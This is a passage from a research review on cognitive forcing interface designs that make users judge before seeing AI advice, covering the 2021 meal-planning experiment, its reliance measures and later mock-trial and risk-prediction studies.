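# Asking users to judge first: cognitive forcing designs for AI moral advice

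## The designs, and how their effect is measured

Cognitive forcing designs present a computer's advice in ways that make people think before the advice can take effect. The user may first have to record an opinion, wait, press a button or write something. Designers add these steps because people often accept advice from artificial intelligence (AI) without checking it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites a series of studies in which people followed an AI's wrong suggestion when they would have chosen better alone. Adding explanations has mostly failed to solve the problem, and in some studies the mere presence of an explanation increased people's trust in bad advice.

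Researchers have tested these designs mostly on tasks with a right answer. People also ask chatbots questions that have no right answer, or none that everybody accepts. The case for making users think first looks stronger for these questions, but there is less evidence on them.

### One question under five designs

In an invented case, a woman's 84-year-old father lives alone and has fallen twice this year. He wants to stay in his house. She lives an hour away, is worn out, and asks a chatbot whether she should move him into a care home.

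In an advice-first design, the chatbot immediately tells her that a move is probably right and gives its reasons, and her own thinking starts from there. Ordinary chatbots work this way.

A judge-first design asks the user to fill in a short form before she sees the AI's advice. If the question is whether a man should move, she might mark her view on a scale from 0 (he should certainly stay) to 100 (he should certainly move). She can change her mark after the advice appears. Buçinca and colleagues built a version in which people made a decision alone, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then revise their decision. The researchers expected people to read the explanation more closely when the AI disagreed with them, because people would want to know why.

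In a delayed design, the user asks for advice and has to wait before it appears. In the version that Buçinca and colleagues tested, people saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing an image, although the suggestions had been prepared in advance. The researchers hoped people would form a guess during the wait and then check the advice against it. But a user may spend the wait reading email instead of thinking about the question, and the software cannot detect the difference. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and adds that a fixed delay also penalises people who have already thought the question through.

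An on-request design shows advice only when the user presses a button for it. Buçinca and colleagues call this a light form of forcing. One reason for it is that people can resist unsolicited advice that goes against their first idea. The design makes most sense for software that offers advice unprompted, as a hospital system might. The daughter has already asked by typing her question, so the nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be to discuss her father's situation with her and give a verdict only if she asks for one.

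Finally, a required-engagement design makes the daughter do some of the work. Su and colleagues built one for writing essays, and their participants used it to write about the four-day working week. The chatbot would only coach them until their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. After that, it would write text for them. A progress ring showed how close they were to that point, counting a complete position and a complete argument as 50% each and a half-formed version of either as 25%. In the care home case, the daughter would have to write something like "I think he should stay, because he would lose his neighbours" before the chatbot gave its opinion.

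This closes a gap in the judge-first form, where anyone can drag a slider to 50 without thinking. It also requires software to decide what counts as an argument. Su and colleagues used a language model for this and checked it on 30 essays that already had reference labels. It scored 91.5% on a measure that penalises both missed and false detections, and 83.6% when every type of passage counted equally. But essays have a conventional structure that a worried message about a parent may lack, and a classifier could turn away someone who has thought hard but written little.

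Designs that require work from users also take time, so a good result might come from the work or just from the delay. Su and colleagues therefore added a group whose chatbot unlocked on a schedule copied from an earlier participant, regardless of what the current participant had written.

The obstacle can also come after the advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Before they could accept or reject the result, some had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, and others had to work out what would change if one step were different. This is still an advice-first design by the definitions used here, because users see the AI's output before recording any judgment. Whether to force some thinking is therefore a separate choice from whether judgment or advice comes first.

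### Where cognitive forcing comes from

The idea comes from medicine. Pat Croskerry described it for emergency departments in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He argued that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors there, and that doctors can learn to interrupt them. Some of his strategies apply to any case, while the most specific target known pitfalls of particular diagnoses.

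Ten years later, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, placed these strategies in a wider family of forcing functions that vary in strength. A strong one is removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards so that nurses can't pick one up by mistake. Nudges and clinical sayings are at the weak end. A cognitive forcing function relies on the doctor to step back from a first impression and consider alternatives, for instance by ruling out the worst case or looking for evidence of the opposite diagnosis.

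Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are the familiar forms. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors*, proposed several kinds, and Chew, van Merriënboer and Durning (2016), in *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors*, reproduce the general one. Its time-out has the doctor stop and answer five questions:

- Was I comprehensive?
- Did I consider the flaws of thinking by rule of thumb?
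- Did any other bias affect my judgment?
- Do I need to make the diagnosis now, or can I wait?
- What is the worst-case scenario?

The fourth would serve the daughter rather well.

The closest medical precedent for the judge-first design is a habit that Croskerry and colleagues call exposure control. Some emergency physicians do not read the nurse's notes until they have examined the patient. Doctors can also discourage patients and colleagues from passing on another physician's diagnosis before they have formed their own view. Croskerry and colleagues could not point to any published examples of the practice, so AI researchers later inherited something closer to a professional custom than a proven technique.

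These designs rest on a theory that people think at two speeds. Fast thinking, which psychologists call System 1, is habitual and effortless and relies on patterns and rules of thumb. Slow thinking, or System 2, is deliberate and tiring. Most daily decisions use fast thinking, and they mostly turn out well. Experts depend on it too, since much of expertise is quick recognition built up over years. But fast thinking also produces predictable mistakes, and the theory's remedy is a well-timed prompt to think slowly.

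Buçinca and colleagues used the theory to explain why people follow bad AI advice. Checking each suggestion takes effort, which people avoid, so they form a general impression of the AI's competence and rely on that instead. They take an explanation as another sign of competence rather than reading it closely. If this is right, better explanations alone will not help much, and something has to interrupt the habit when people decide. Forcing designs should therefore reduce the acceptance of wrong advice, and people should like them less. Buçinca and colleagues tested both predictions in an experiment on meal planning. Earlier researchers had already tried delaying an algorithm's recommendation or having people decide before they saw it.

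Evidence from medicine gives some reason for caution. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, reviewed attempts to improve doctors' reasoning and found that cognitive forcing and guided reflection consistently helped. Other summaries are less favourable. A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a study in which two kinds of checklist did not significantly improve the reading of heart traces, although earlier studies had found a benefit from one of them. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* concludes that evidence for such strategies in healthcare is limited. *Diagnostic Reboot* describes an experiment in which a prompt to slow down and think about the case made no difference to accuracy.

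Some of this disagreement goes back to a dispute about what causes diagnostic errors. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes researchers as divided over whether most errors come from biased, hasty thinking or from other flaws, such as gaps in knowledge. A pause can help with haste, but it doesn't help a doctor who has never heard of the disease. The daughter is in a similar position if she does not know what home care costs or what her father most fears about moving. Waiting thirty seconds will not tell her, though having to write down a reason might show her what she does not know.

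### First judgment, advice, second judgment

Researchers mostly use the judge-advisor method to measure how much advice changes people's answers. A person, the judge, answers a question alone, receives a recommendation from an advisor, here an AI, and answers again. Most of the measures below are calculated from the difference between the two answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI and found that 20 used this sequence or a longer version of it. Only four, some of them parts of larger projects, showed the advice alongside the question. Researchers ask for a first answer because without one they cannot see whether anyone changed their mind.

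Recording people's first judgment before showing them advice is itself a judge-first design. If a researcher does this with every participant, the results show only how people respond to advice after taking a position. To test how they would have responded had the advice come first, the researcher needs a second, randomly assigned group who see the advice straight away. This group gives no first judgment, so the researcher can compare only the two groups' final answers.

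Where a first judgment exists and the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose the daughter first marks 30, leaning towards letting her father stay. The chatbot's advice amounts to 80. She reconsiders and marks 45. She has moved 15 of a possible 50 points towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 15/50 = 0.30. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved halfway towards it, and 1 that she adopted it completely. If she had moved away from the advice, to 20, the value would be negative.

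The formula is undefined when the first judgment equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. When the two are close, small movements can produce extreme scores. For example, someone who goes from 75 to 85 after advice of 80 scores 2.0. The formula also doesn't measure whether a person changed sides. The daughter, who moved from 30 to 45, and someone who moves from 40 to 52 after the same advice both score 0.30, but the daughter is still inclined to keep her father at home and the other person has changed sides.

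For yes-or-no decisions, researchers use the switch rate, the share of people who reverse their first decision after receiving opposing advice. Opposing advice recommends the option the person did not choose. If 100 people decide to keep the parent at home, all of them read a chatbot's case for the care home, and 25 change their decision, the switch rate is 25%.

That figure overstates the effect of the advice, because some of the 25 would have changed their answers anyway. People who face a hard question twice sometimes answer it differently, because they have thought again or were close to undecided from the start. Researchers use a comparison group to estimate how many do so. If 10 out of 100 similar people reverse after receiving no advice, the chatbot accounts for about 15 of the 25. Some experiments instead give the comparison group advice that supports their first answer. Agreement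 may steady people, so perhaps only 4 in 100 of them reverse, and the gap widens to 21 points although the opposing advice is no more persuasive. Comparing switch rates across experiments, including those in which AI advice has moved moral judgments, therefore requires checking which baseline the researchers used.

The switch fraction is easy to confuse with the switch rate. Raees and Papangelis define the switch fraction as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the AI's advice, whether or not the advice disagreed with them. An AI that mostly agrees with its users will tend to produce a low switch fraction, however persuasive it is when it disagrees. The agreement fraction, the percentage of decisions that match the advice, overstates the AI's influence because it includes decisions that people would have made without it.

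### Overreliance

These numbers don't measure whether people were right to move, so researchers also measure overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice. Buçinca and colleagues counted how often people agreed with the AI on questions where it had made a mistake. The opposite error, underreliance, is rejecting correct advice. Researchers need to measure both, because a design that made people suspicious of everything would bring overreliance close to zero but also make them reject all the good advice.

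Even when the correct answers are known, researchers count overreliance in more than one way. A doctor might misread an X-ray, get the same misreading from the AI, and stick with it. The older method, which Raees and Papangelis found in about ten of their 22 studies, counts this as overreliance because the final answer matches the wrong advice. A stricter method, introduced in 2023 and since used about as often, excludes this case because the advice changed nothing. It counts only cases where the doctor first read the X-ray correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong reading. This seems closer to what people fear from AI advice. It also requires a first judgment, which is another reason the judge-first sequence has become standard in experiments.

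There is no agreed answer to whether the daughter should move her father, so nobody can mark the chatbot's advice as right or wrong. Overreliance is measured by how often people accept wrong advice, so it can't be measured here.

The weight of advice and the switch rate still work, since neither needs a right answer, but they count every change in judgment, whatever the reason. A daughter may go from 30 to 45 because the chatbot sounded sure of itself, or because its answer raised something she had overlooked, such as who would find her father if he fell at night. Her weight of advice is 0.30 either way. Any measure that replaces overreliance on moral questions would have to tell these cases apart.

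## The 2021 meal-planning experiment

Buçinca and colleagues chose a task that has right answers and that people could attempt without training. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and swapped it for something with few carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Papers on AI advice still cite the experiment as evidence that forcing designs make people accept fewer wrong suggestions. It is good evidence for that, up to a point, but the papers often omit that people with forcing designs did no better over the whole task than people who saw the advice immediately.

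### The task and the simulated AI

For each question, participants first chose which ingredient to remove, from a list of about ten that included the main ingredients in the photograph and several others. They then chose a replacement from a second list of ten. Someone guessing at random would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

The first choice was clear-cut, because every meal contained one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest. For the replacement, the researchers needed a formula. They took a database of the flavour molecules in 936 ingredients and scored the similarity of any two ingredients, A and B, as the number of molecules they share divided by the number that occur in either:

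similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one ingredient has 40 flavour molecules, another has 30, and they share 20, they have 50 distinct molecules between them and a similarity of 20/50 = 0.4. The researchers kept the ten most similar ingredients and ranked them by the harmonic mean of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction. The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which is low unless both numbers are fairly high. A replacement with a similarity of 0.4 that cut carbohydrates by 90% would score about 0.55, compared with 0.65 for an ordinary average.

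Only the top-ranked replacement counted as correct, so a sensible swap that the formula ranked second counted as a mistake. This helps explain why few people got both choices right, even with good advice. The ingredient choice is the cleaner measure.

The researchers wrote the AI's suggestions in advance to control its errors. In 75% of meals it recognised the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and recommended the best replacements. In the other 25% it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which was always low in carbohydrates. On a plate of steak, chips and broccoli, for example, it might miss the chips and suggest replacing the broccoli. The screen also listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that the chips were missing from it. This made the mistakes fairly easy to catch,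 so the task favoured any design that gets people to check.

### Six versions of the screen

The experiment compared six versions of the same task:

- **No AI.** People saw the photograph and the two menus.
- **Explanation.** They also saw the AI's list of ingredients and its top four replacements immediately, each with its estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity.
- **Explanation with confidence.** When the AI was unsure, an extra line gave its confidence as a percentage.
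- **On request.** The suggestion and explanation stayed hidden until people pressed a button.
- **Judge-first.** People made both choices before the advice appeared and could then change them.
- **Delayed.** The advice appeared after a 30-second wait.

The two versions that gave advice immediately are the plain designs, and the last three are the forcing designs. All five versions with an AI used the same kind of explanation, so the plain and forcing designs differed in when and how people could see it.

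The researchers recruited 260 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They dropped 49 who kept trying to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate, which suggested they weren't making an effort, and another 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not report. That left 199 people, who each answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block. The first question in each block was practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12 scored questions. Participants earned $2.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, and the top performer in each of three batches earned a $3 bonus, so most had little financial reason to check the AI carefully.

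### When the advice was wrong

On the questions where the AI was wrong, people using the plain designs chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Other participants, who answered the same questions with no AI, were right 49% of the time. People using the forcing designs were right 27% of the time, so forcing recovered a bit less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

Overreliance on the ingredient choice was 64% with the plain designs and 48% with the forcing designs, a statistically significant difference. People's own mistakes made up about the same share of answers in both groups (27% and 26%). This suggests that the additional people who resisted the AI's mistake with the forcing designs mostly chose the right answer.

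An acceptance rate of 64% means people accepted about 1.9 of the three wrong suggestions in each block, and the 48% rate with forcing designs means they accepted about 1.4. A person would have to answer about 24 questions with a forcing design to avoid accepting one wrong suggestion. That is a real improvement, but people still accepted almost half of the wrong suggestions.

The result was weaker for the complete decision, where people counted as overreliant only if they agreed with the AI on both the ingredient and its replacement. Overreliance was 30% with plain designs and 26% with forcing, which was not a significant difference. Fully correct answers rose significantly with forcing, from 3% to 9%, but people with no AI reached 18%. The experiment therefore showed that forcing reduced overreliance for the ingredient choice, but did not establish this for the whole decision.

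Some of the measured overreliance probably had nothing to do with the AI. People working alone chose the wrong ingredient about half the time, and some must have picked the one the AI would have suggested. If these people had seen the advice, the researchers would have counted them as overreliant. The stricter measure of overreliance would exclude these cases, but it requires the answer people gave before seeing the advice, which only the judge-first version recorded.

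The experiment also doesn't show which forcing design works best. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, and their main figures average them together, so the 48% combines results from deciding first, waiting and pressing a button. Their analysis of wrong advice covers 663 answers from the five versions with an AI. At three answers per block, that makes 221 blocks, or about 44 for each version if they were evenly spread. With so few, one design could have been considerably better than another without the difference being statistically significant. People who cite the paper in favour of asking users to judge first are citing an average of three designs, only one of which does that.

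A low rate of overreliance in the on-request design is also hard to interpret, because people can't accept a wrong suggestion they never opened. The low rate might mean that people examined the advice more carefully after asking for it, or that many never asked for it.

### The whole task

Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would also improve performance over all the questions, including those where the AI was right. Having an AI helped a lot, but forcing added no detectable benefit. People got both choices right 35% of the time with plain designs, 33% with forcing and 17% with no AI. On the ingredient choice alone, the figures were 56%, 57% and 42%.

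*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers the obvious explanation, which is that forcing also made people rely less on the AI when it was right. The 2021 averages allow a rough check. A quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, and people with plain designs got 8% of those ingredients right. To reach 56% overall, they must have got about 72% right when the AI was right, since 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.56. The same sum for the forcing designs gives 67%. Converted to questions per block, the ingredient choices look like this:

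| Average per block of 12 questions | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient where the AI was wrong (3 questions) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Right ingredient where the AI was right (9 questions) | 3.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Right ingredient over all 12 questions | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

Cognitive forcing raised people's average score by a little over half a question where the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by almost as much where the AI was right. The drop is small and calculated from rounded averages, so it could be due to chance.

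Someone who accepted every suggestion without reading it would have scored 9 out of 12, beating the average in every group, but would have had an overreliance rate of 100%. Reducing overreliance and improving decisions are different goals, so a designer has to decide which mistakes matter more. In meal planning, accepting a wrong suggestion does about as much harm as refusing a good one, but in a hospital it could do much more.

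The net effect of forcing also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If forcing raises people's accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, the net effect is 0.19e − 0.05(1 − e), where e is the share of wrong advice. This is zero when e is about 0.21, close to the simulated AI's error rate of 25%. If an AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the same designs would lead to nearly four fewer correct answers per hundred questions, or about one more if forcing did not actually reduce accuracy on good advice. In both cases, forcing helps less as the AI becomes more accurate.

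Buçinca and colleagues drew a similar lesson and suggested adaptive systems that use forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. These systems would take into account how uncertain the AI is and who is using it.

### Whether people minded

The paper is also known for reporting that people least like the designs that protect them best, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the designs reduce overreliance.

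After each block, people rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Forcing did not significantly change average trust in the AI's suggestions (3.91 with plain designs, 3.72 with forcing) or willingness to use the system frequently (3.78 and 3.62). People found the task about equally difficult with either design (2.86 and 2.84), and much harder with no AI (3.66). The only clear difference between the two designs was that people found the system more complex with forcing (2.64 with plain designs, 2.95 with forcing).

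It is unclear what the complexity rating measured. The version with no AI had the simplest screen, a photograph and two menus, yet people gave it the highest complexity score, 3.19. They may have been rating how hard the task felt, or how much the screen left them to do. The 2.95 may therefore not mean that people objected to the extra buttons and waiting.

The claim of a trade-off rests mainly on correlations between ratings and performance. When the AI was wrong, people with higher trust and preference ratings gave worse answers, and people who found the task harder did better on the ingredient choice. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted a negative correlation, but one can arise even if the design annoys nobody. A person who tends to trust machines may rate any AI highly and accept its mistakes whichever version she uses. People also gave their ratings after the block, and someone who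 had just caught the AI missing the chips would have good reason to trust it less. Her lower rating would be a sign that the design had worked, since an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time deserves some distrust.

Forcing may still have drawbacks. The small differences in trust and preference were in the direction the researchers expected, and a larger study might confirm them. The participants were also paid workers in a 15-minute session, with no rival app to switch to. Buçinca and colleagues expected users to resist such systems and fewer people to adopt them.

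The study's list of measures does not include time, but waiting 30 seconds on each of 13 questions adds up to six and a half minutes per block. Two blocks and the questionnaires took about 15 minutes on average. The judge-first version has no fixed delay, but people have to make each decision and then look at it again.

### Who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues were concerned that forcing might mostly help people who were already doing well, so they looked at need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Earlier research had found that people high in this trait seek out more information and process it more deeply, while people low in it rely more on surface cues such as the authority of a source. Participants answered a four-question version of the standard questionnaire after their first block, and the researchers split them into two groups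 at the median score.

The high group was much better at the task. Across the plain and forcing designs, its members got both choices right 44% of the time, against 23% for the low group. The paper's conclusion is that forcing benefited the high group more. On questions where the AI was wrong, the results were as follows:

| Share of answers when the AI was wrong | High group, plain | High group, forcing | Low group, plain | Low group, forcing |
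|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Some other wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The conclusion fits the last row best. Forcing significantly raised the high group's rate of fully correct answers but not the low group's. On the ingredient choice, however, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts, 21 and 17 percentage points.

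Overreliance on the ingredient fell significantly in the high group, by 20 points, and by 13 points in the low group, which was not significant. These results don't prove that forcing protects only people who like to think, because a significant and a non-significant reduction can be close in size, and the paper reports no direct test of whether the two groups' gains differed. The reductions differ by 7 points, with a standard error of roughly 10 if the four averages are treated as independent, so the data are compatible with a sizeable difference between the groups and with none.

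The table also shows that people who dislike effort accepted less bad advice with plain designs. The low group accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 50% of the time, compared with 77% for the high group. Even with forcing, the high group accepted more wrong suggestions (57%) than the low group did without it. But the low group found the right ingredient just as rarely, so it wasn't more discerning. Its members made more mistakes of their own, and some may have ignored the AI because they were paying little attention to anything on the screen.

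The ratings also differed unexpectedly between the groups. In the high group, trust fell significantly under forcing, from 3.89 to 3.56, and willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. The low group's trust was 3.93 either way, and its willingness to use the system rose slightly but not significantly. People who enjoy thinking therefore gained at least as much from the forcing designs as the low group did, but liked them less. Buçinca and colleagues suggested that stricter designs might suit people low in need for cognition, who seemed willing to tolerate them. They left this as a hypothesis for later research, since the experiment didn't make any version stricter for one group than for the other.

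### Later tests

Later experiments have varied the task, the kind of forcing and the AI, with mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative chatbots, cites one that stays fairly close to the original. In it, 373 people used AI recommendations to judge the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The failure matters because the idea of forcing came from doctors' decisions, but spotting bias in a judgment about a patient is much harder than noticing that a list leaves out the chips.

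How easily people can check the advice may explain much of the variation. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) showed people only part of an explanation to make them think more. In one study 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with a bare suggestion, but full explanations reduced it more. On tasks like these, a full explanation lets people check the answer quickly, and withholding part of it seems to have made checking harder without prompting enough extra thought to compensate.

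The tests with language models support forcing designs less than their summaries suggest. Ghosh and colleagues planted errors in three of five writing plans produced by GPT-4o and had 214 people review the plans. One group answered the questions about assumptions, another answered the what-if questions, a third answered both, and a control group answered neither. Overreliance, which here meant accepting a plan or draft with a planted error, was lowest with the questions about assumptions and highest with the what-if questions. Only the difference between those two groups was significant. The control group fell between them, and no forcing design did significantly better than it. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance".

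A second analysis in the same paper makes the result even less clear. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, people who answered the questions about assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback, yet their raw accuracy was the highest of any group. People were also more accurate on the plans with errors in the adjusted analysis, but less accurate on them in the raw figures. The simplest explanation is that the statistical model was predicting mistakes and the researchers read its output as accuracy. If so, the questions about assumptions did beat the control, at least before correcting for the number of comparisons. Until somebody checks the coding, the result supports neither side very strongly.

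Participants also rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although overreliance was highest with them. This fits the 2021 claim that people do not prefer the designs that protect them best. The results for the two kinds of forcing differ enough to make the comparison meaningful. A simple dislike of effort does not seem to explain the preference, because cognitive load did not differ significantly among the groups.

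Ashktorab and colleagues tried forcing functions against hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make up. Their designs, called read first, highlight and formulate, pushed people to consider their own decision first. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles that people give language models in decisions, cites this work for the finding that forcing may worsen automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine. This could happen if people who complete the required step feel that they have already checked, and then stop checking.

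Mixed results are common in this field. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions of various kinds improved people's ability to rely on AI at the right times in seven, reduced it in five, and had no clear effect in six.

The evidence on need for cognition remains just as uneven. De Jong and colleagues found that people high in the trait benefited more from explanations. Cau (2025), in a loan-approval experiment with AI help, found no significant difference between high and low groups in accuracy or mental effort. That experiment varied explanations, not forcing designs, but it is another reason to doubt that designers can use a personality questionnaire to determine who needs which interface.

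Two of the 2021 researchers' own ideas have done better. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) built the adaptive system that the earlier paper had proposed. They first had 142 people make decisions about exercise prescriptions with four kinds of support, chosen at random, including advice on request and an explanation without a recommendation. They then used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions work best in which situations, to pick the support for each person and question. The software took into account the AI's certainty, an estimate of what the person knew, and the person's need for cognition. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version trained for accuracy beat every other kind of support, including immediate advice on every question. People and AI together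 also outperformed either alone, whereas the 2021 designs had fallen far short of this. Training the software to help people learn the task worked less well, beating the accuracy version on learning only among people low in need for cognition, and only in the first experiment.

Their data also help explain the puzzling result for the on-request design. People high in need for cognition were more than twice as likely to ask for the advice as people low in it, who rarely asked. In 2021, the button may have made the first group look at the advice more carefully and left the second without any. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise recommends adding friction at critical decision points, which would spare users a forced step before every answer.

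Judge-first designs can also ask for more than a choice. In *AI help me think but for myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people making investment decisions to set out their own reasoning, which an AI then built on. They compared this with an AI that only made recommendations. Building on people's own reasoning fitted better with how they were thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommending AI took less effort to use and gave them more new ideas. Asking people to go first may therefore give them less of what they came to the AI for, especially if they have not yet thought of the options that matter.

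In the meal-planning task, people received one suggestion per question and could not argue with it. A chatbot user, however, can ask follow-up questions, and the chatbot can keep arguing for its suggestion. As of August 2026, *AI Watchdog* knew of no test of forcing designs against manipulation in such conversations.

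## Deciding before seeing the algorithm: mock trials and X-rays

The meal-planning experiment averaged the results of its judge-first design with those of two other forcing designs, so it can't isolate the effect of deciding first. Other studies have compared people who decide before seeing a machine's view with people who decide after, in tasks that involved predicting what defendants would do, weighing witness statements and reading X-rays of dogs. Deciding first slightly improved predictions, made no reliable difference to verdicts in the mock trials, and led radiologists to reject good advice along with bad.

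### Relying less and relying well

Suppose an AI advises a doctor on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80 of them. The doctor accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, 90%, so she accepts 72 right suggestions and 18 wrong ones. Rejecting the other two wrong suggestions gives her the right answer to those questions, so she gets 74 right in total.

A new screen makes her more guarded, and she now accepts 60% of the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong. Overreliance falls from 90% to 60%, which would look like a success in a paper about overreliance. But she now accepts only 48 right suggestions, and her score drops to 56. She is no better at telling the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

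A different screen might help her spot the mistakes. If she still accepted 72 of the 80 right suggestions but only 8 of the 20 wrong ones, she would be relying on the suggestions well and would score 84.

### Predicting what defendants will do

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) gave workers on Mechanical Turk short profiles of 40 real people. One group of 1,156 estimated how likely each criminal defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Another group of 732 estimated how likely each borrower was to default on a loan. Both groups answered in steps of 10% from 0% to 100%. Green and Chen knew what had happened in every case and had trained an algorithm on similar records to make the same predictions.

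They split the participants into six groups. One worked alone, and one saw the algorithm's prediction next to the profile. A third, the judge-first group, made a prediction, then saw the algorithm's and predicted again. The other three groups saw the algorithm's prediction before answering. One had it already filled in on the answer form, one got an explanation with it, and one saw the true outcome after each answer.

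Each prediction earned a score:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who rates a defendant's risk at 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant turns up and stays out of trouble, and 0.51 otherwise.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's prediction shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
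| Judge-first, first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judge-first, final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The judge-first group made the best final predictions in both settings, and its lead over the group that saw the algorithm immediately was statistically significant but tiny. In the defendant task, the lead was worth less than two cents of a possible $2 accuracy bonus.

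Most of the judge-first group's advantage over people working alone was already there in its first predictions, before anyone had seen the algorithm's view of the case. Green and Chen's explanation is that the algorithm's answers on earlier cases had trained people for later ones. People may have learned little more than how often defendants broke the terms of their release. About 32% did, so someone who answered 30% every time, without reading any profiles, would have averaged a score of about 0.78, the same as the judge-first group's final score. People working alone averaged 0.75, which is what someone would get by always answering 50%.

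Higher scores did not mean that people relied on the algorithm well. Green and Chen measured the algorithm's influence on each prediction a participant made, much as other researchers measure the weight of advice, then checked whether it had more influence when its own prediction was better. They found no such relationship in the judge-first group in either setting. Participants in this group also tended to rate the algorithm's overall accuracy lower when it happened to do better on their 40 cases.

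This is a hard test to pass, though. An algorithm that gives a man a 30% risk scores badly if he then misses his trial, but nobody reading his profile could have known that he would. The profiles often gave no sign of the algorithm's error, unlike the meal-planning task, where people could see that the chips were missing from the list.

Deciding first was also associated with less racial bias in how people used the algorithm. Every group that saw its prediction tended to go above it for Black defendants and below it for white ones. The average gap was 2.3 percentage points when the prediction appeared immediately and 0.6 in the judge-first group. Green and Chen report an even larger improvement on a second measure, how much the algorithm raised people's risk estimates. That comparison is less reliable because they measured the change from each person's own first prediction in the judge-first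 group, which would hide any bias in that prediction. In the other groups, they measured it from the average prediction of people who worked without the algorithm.

Software that collects a user's answer first can also use that answer to decide when to give advice, which an advice-first screen can't do. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reused the judge-first procedure to test an assistant that showed its prediction only when it was likely to be closer to the truth than the person's.

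### Witnesses against the machine

The next experiments used invented defendants, so the researchers could decide when the AI would be wrong. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) modelled the task in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* on RisCanvi, a system that officials in Catalonia use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. The system gives its assessment first, and the official confirms or modifies it without recording a view of their own. Officials reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend.

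In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. For each case, they read seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or modified the AI's assessment.

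The results for the third case, in which the AI was wrong, were as follows:

| Share who gave the answer the witnesses supported | Advice-first (76 people) | Judge-first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, before seeing the AI's view | not asked | 66% |
| With the AI's view on the screen | 34% | 43% |
| Own judgment, after seeing the AI's view | 37% | not asked |

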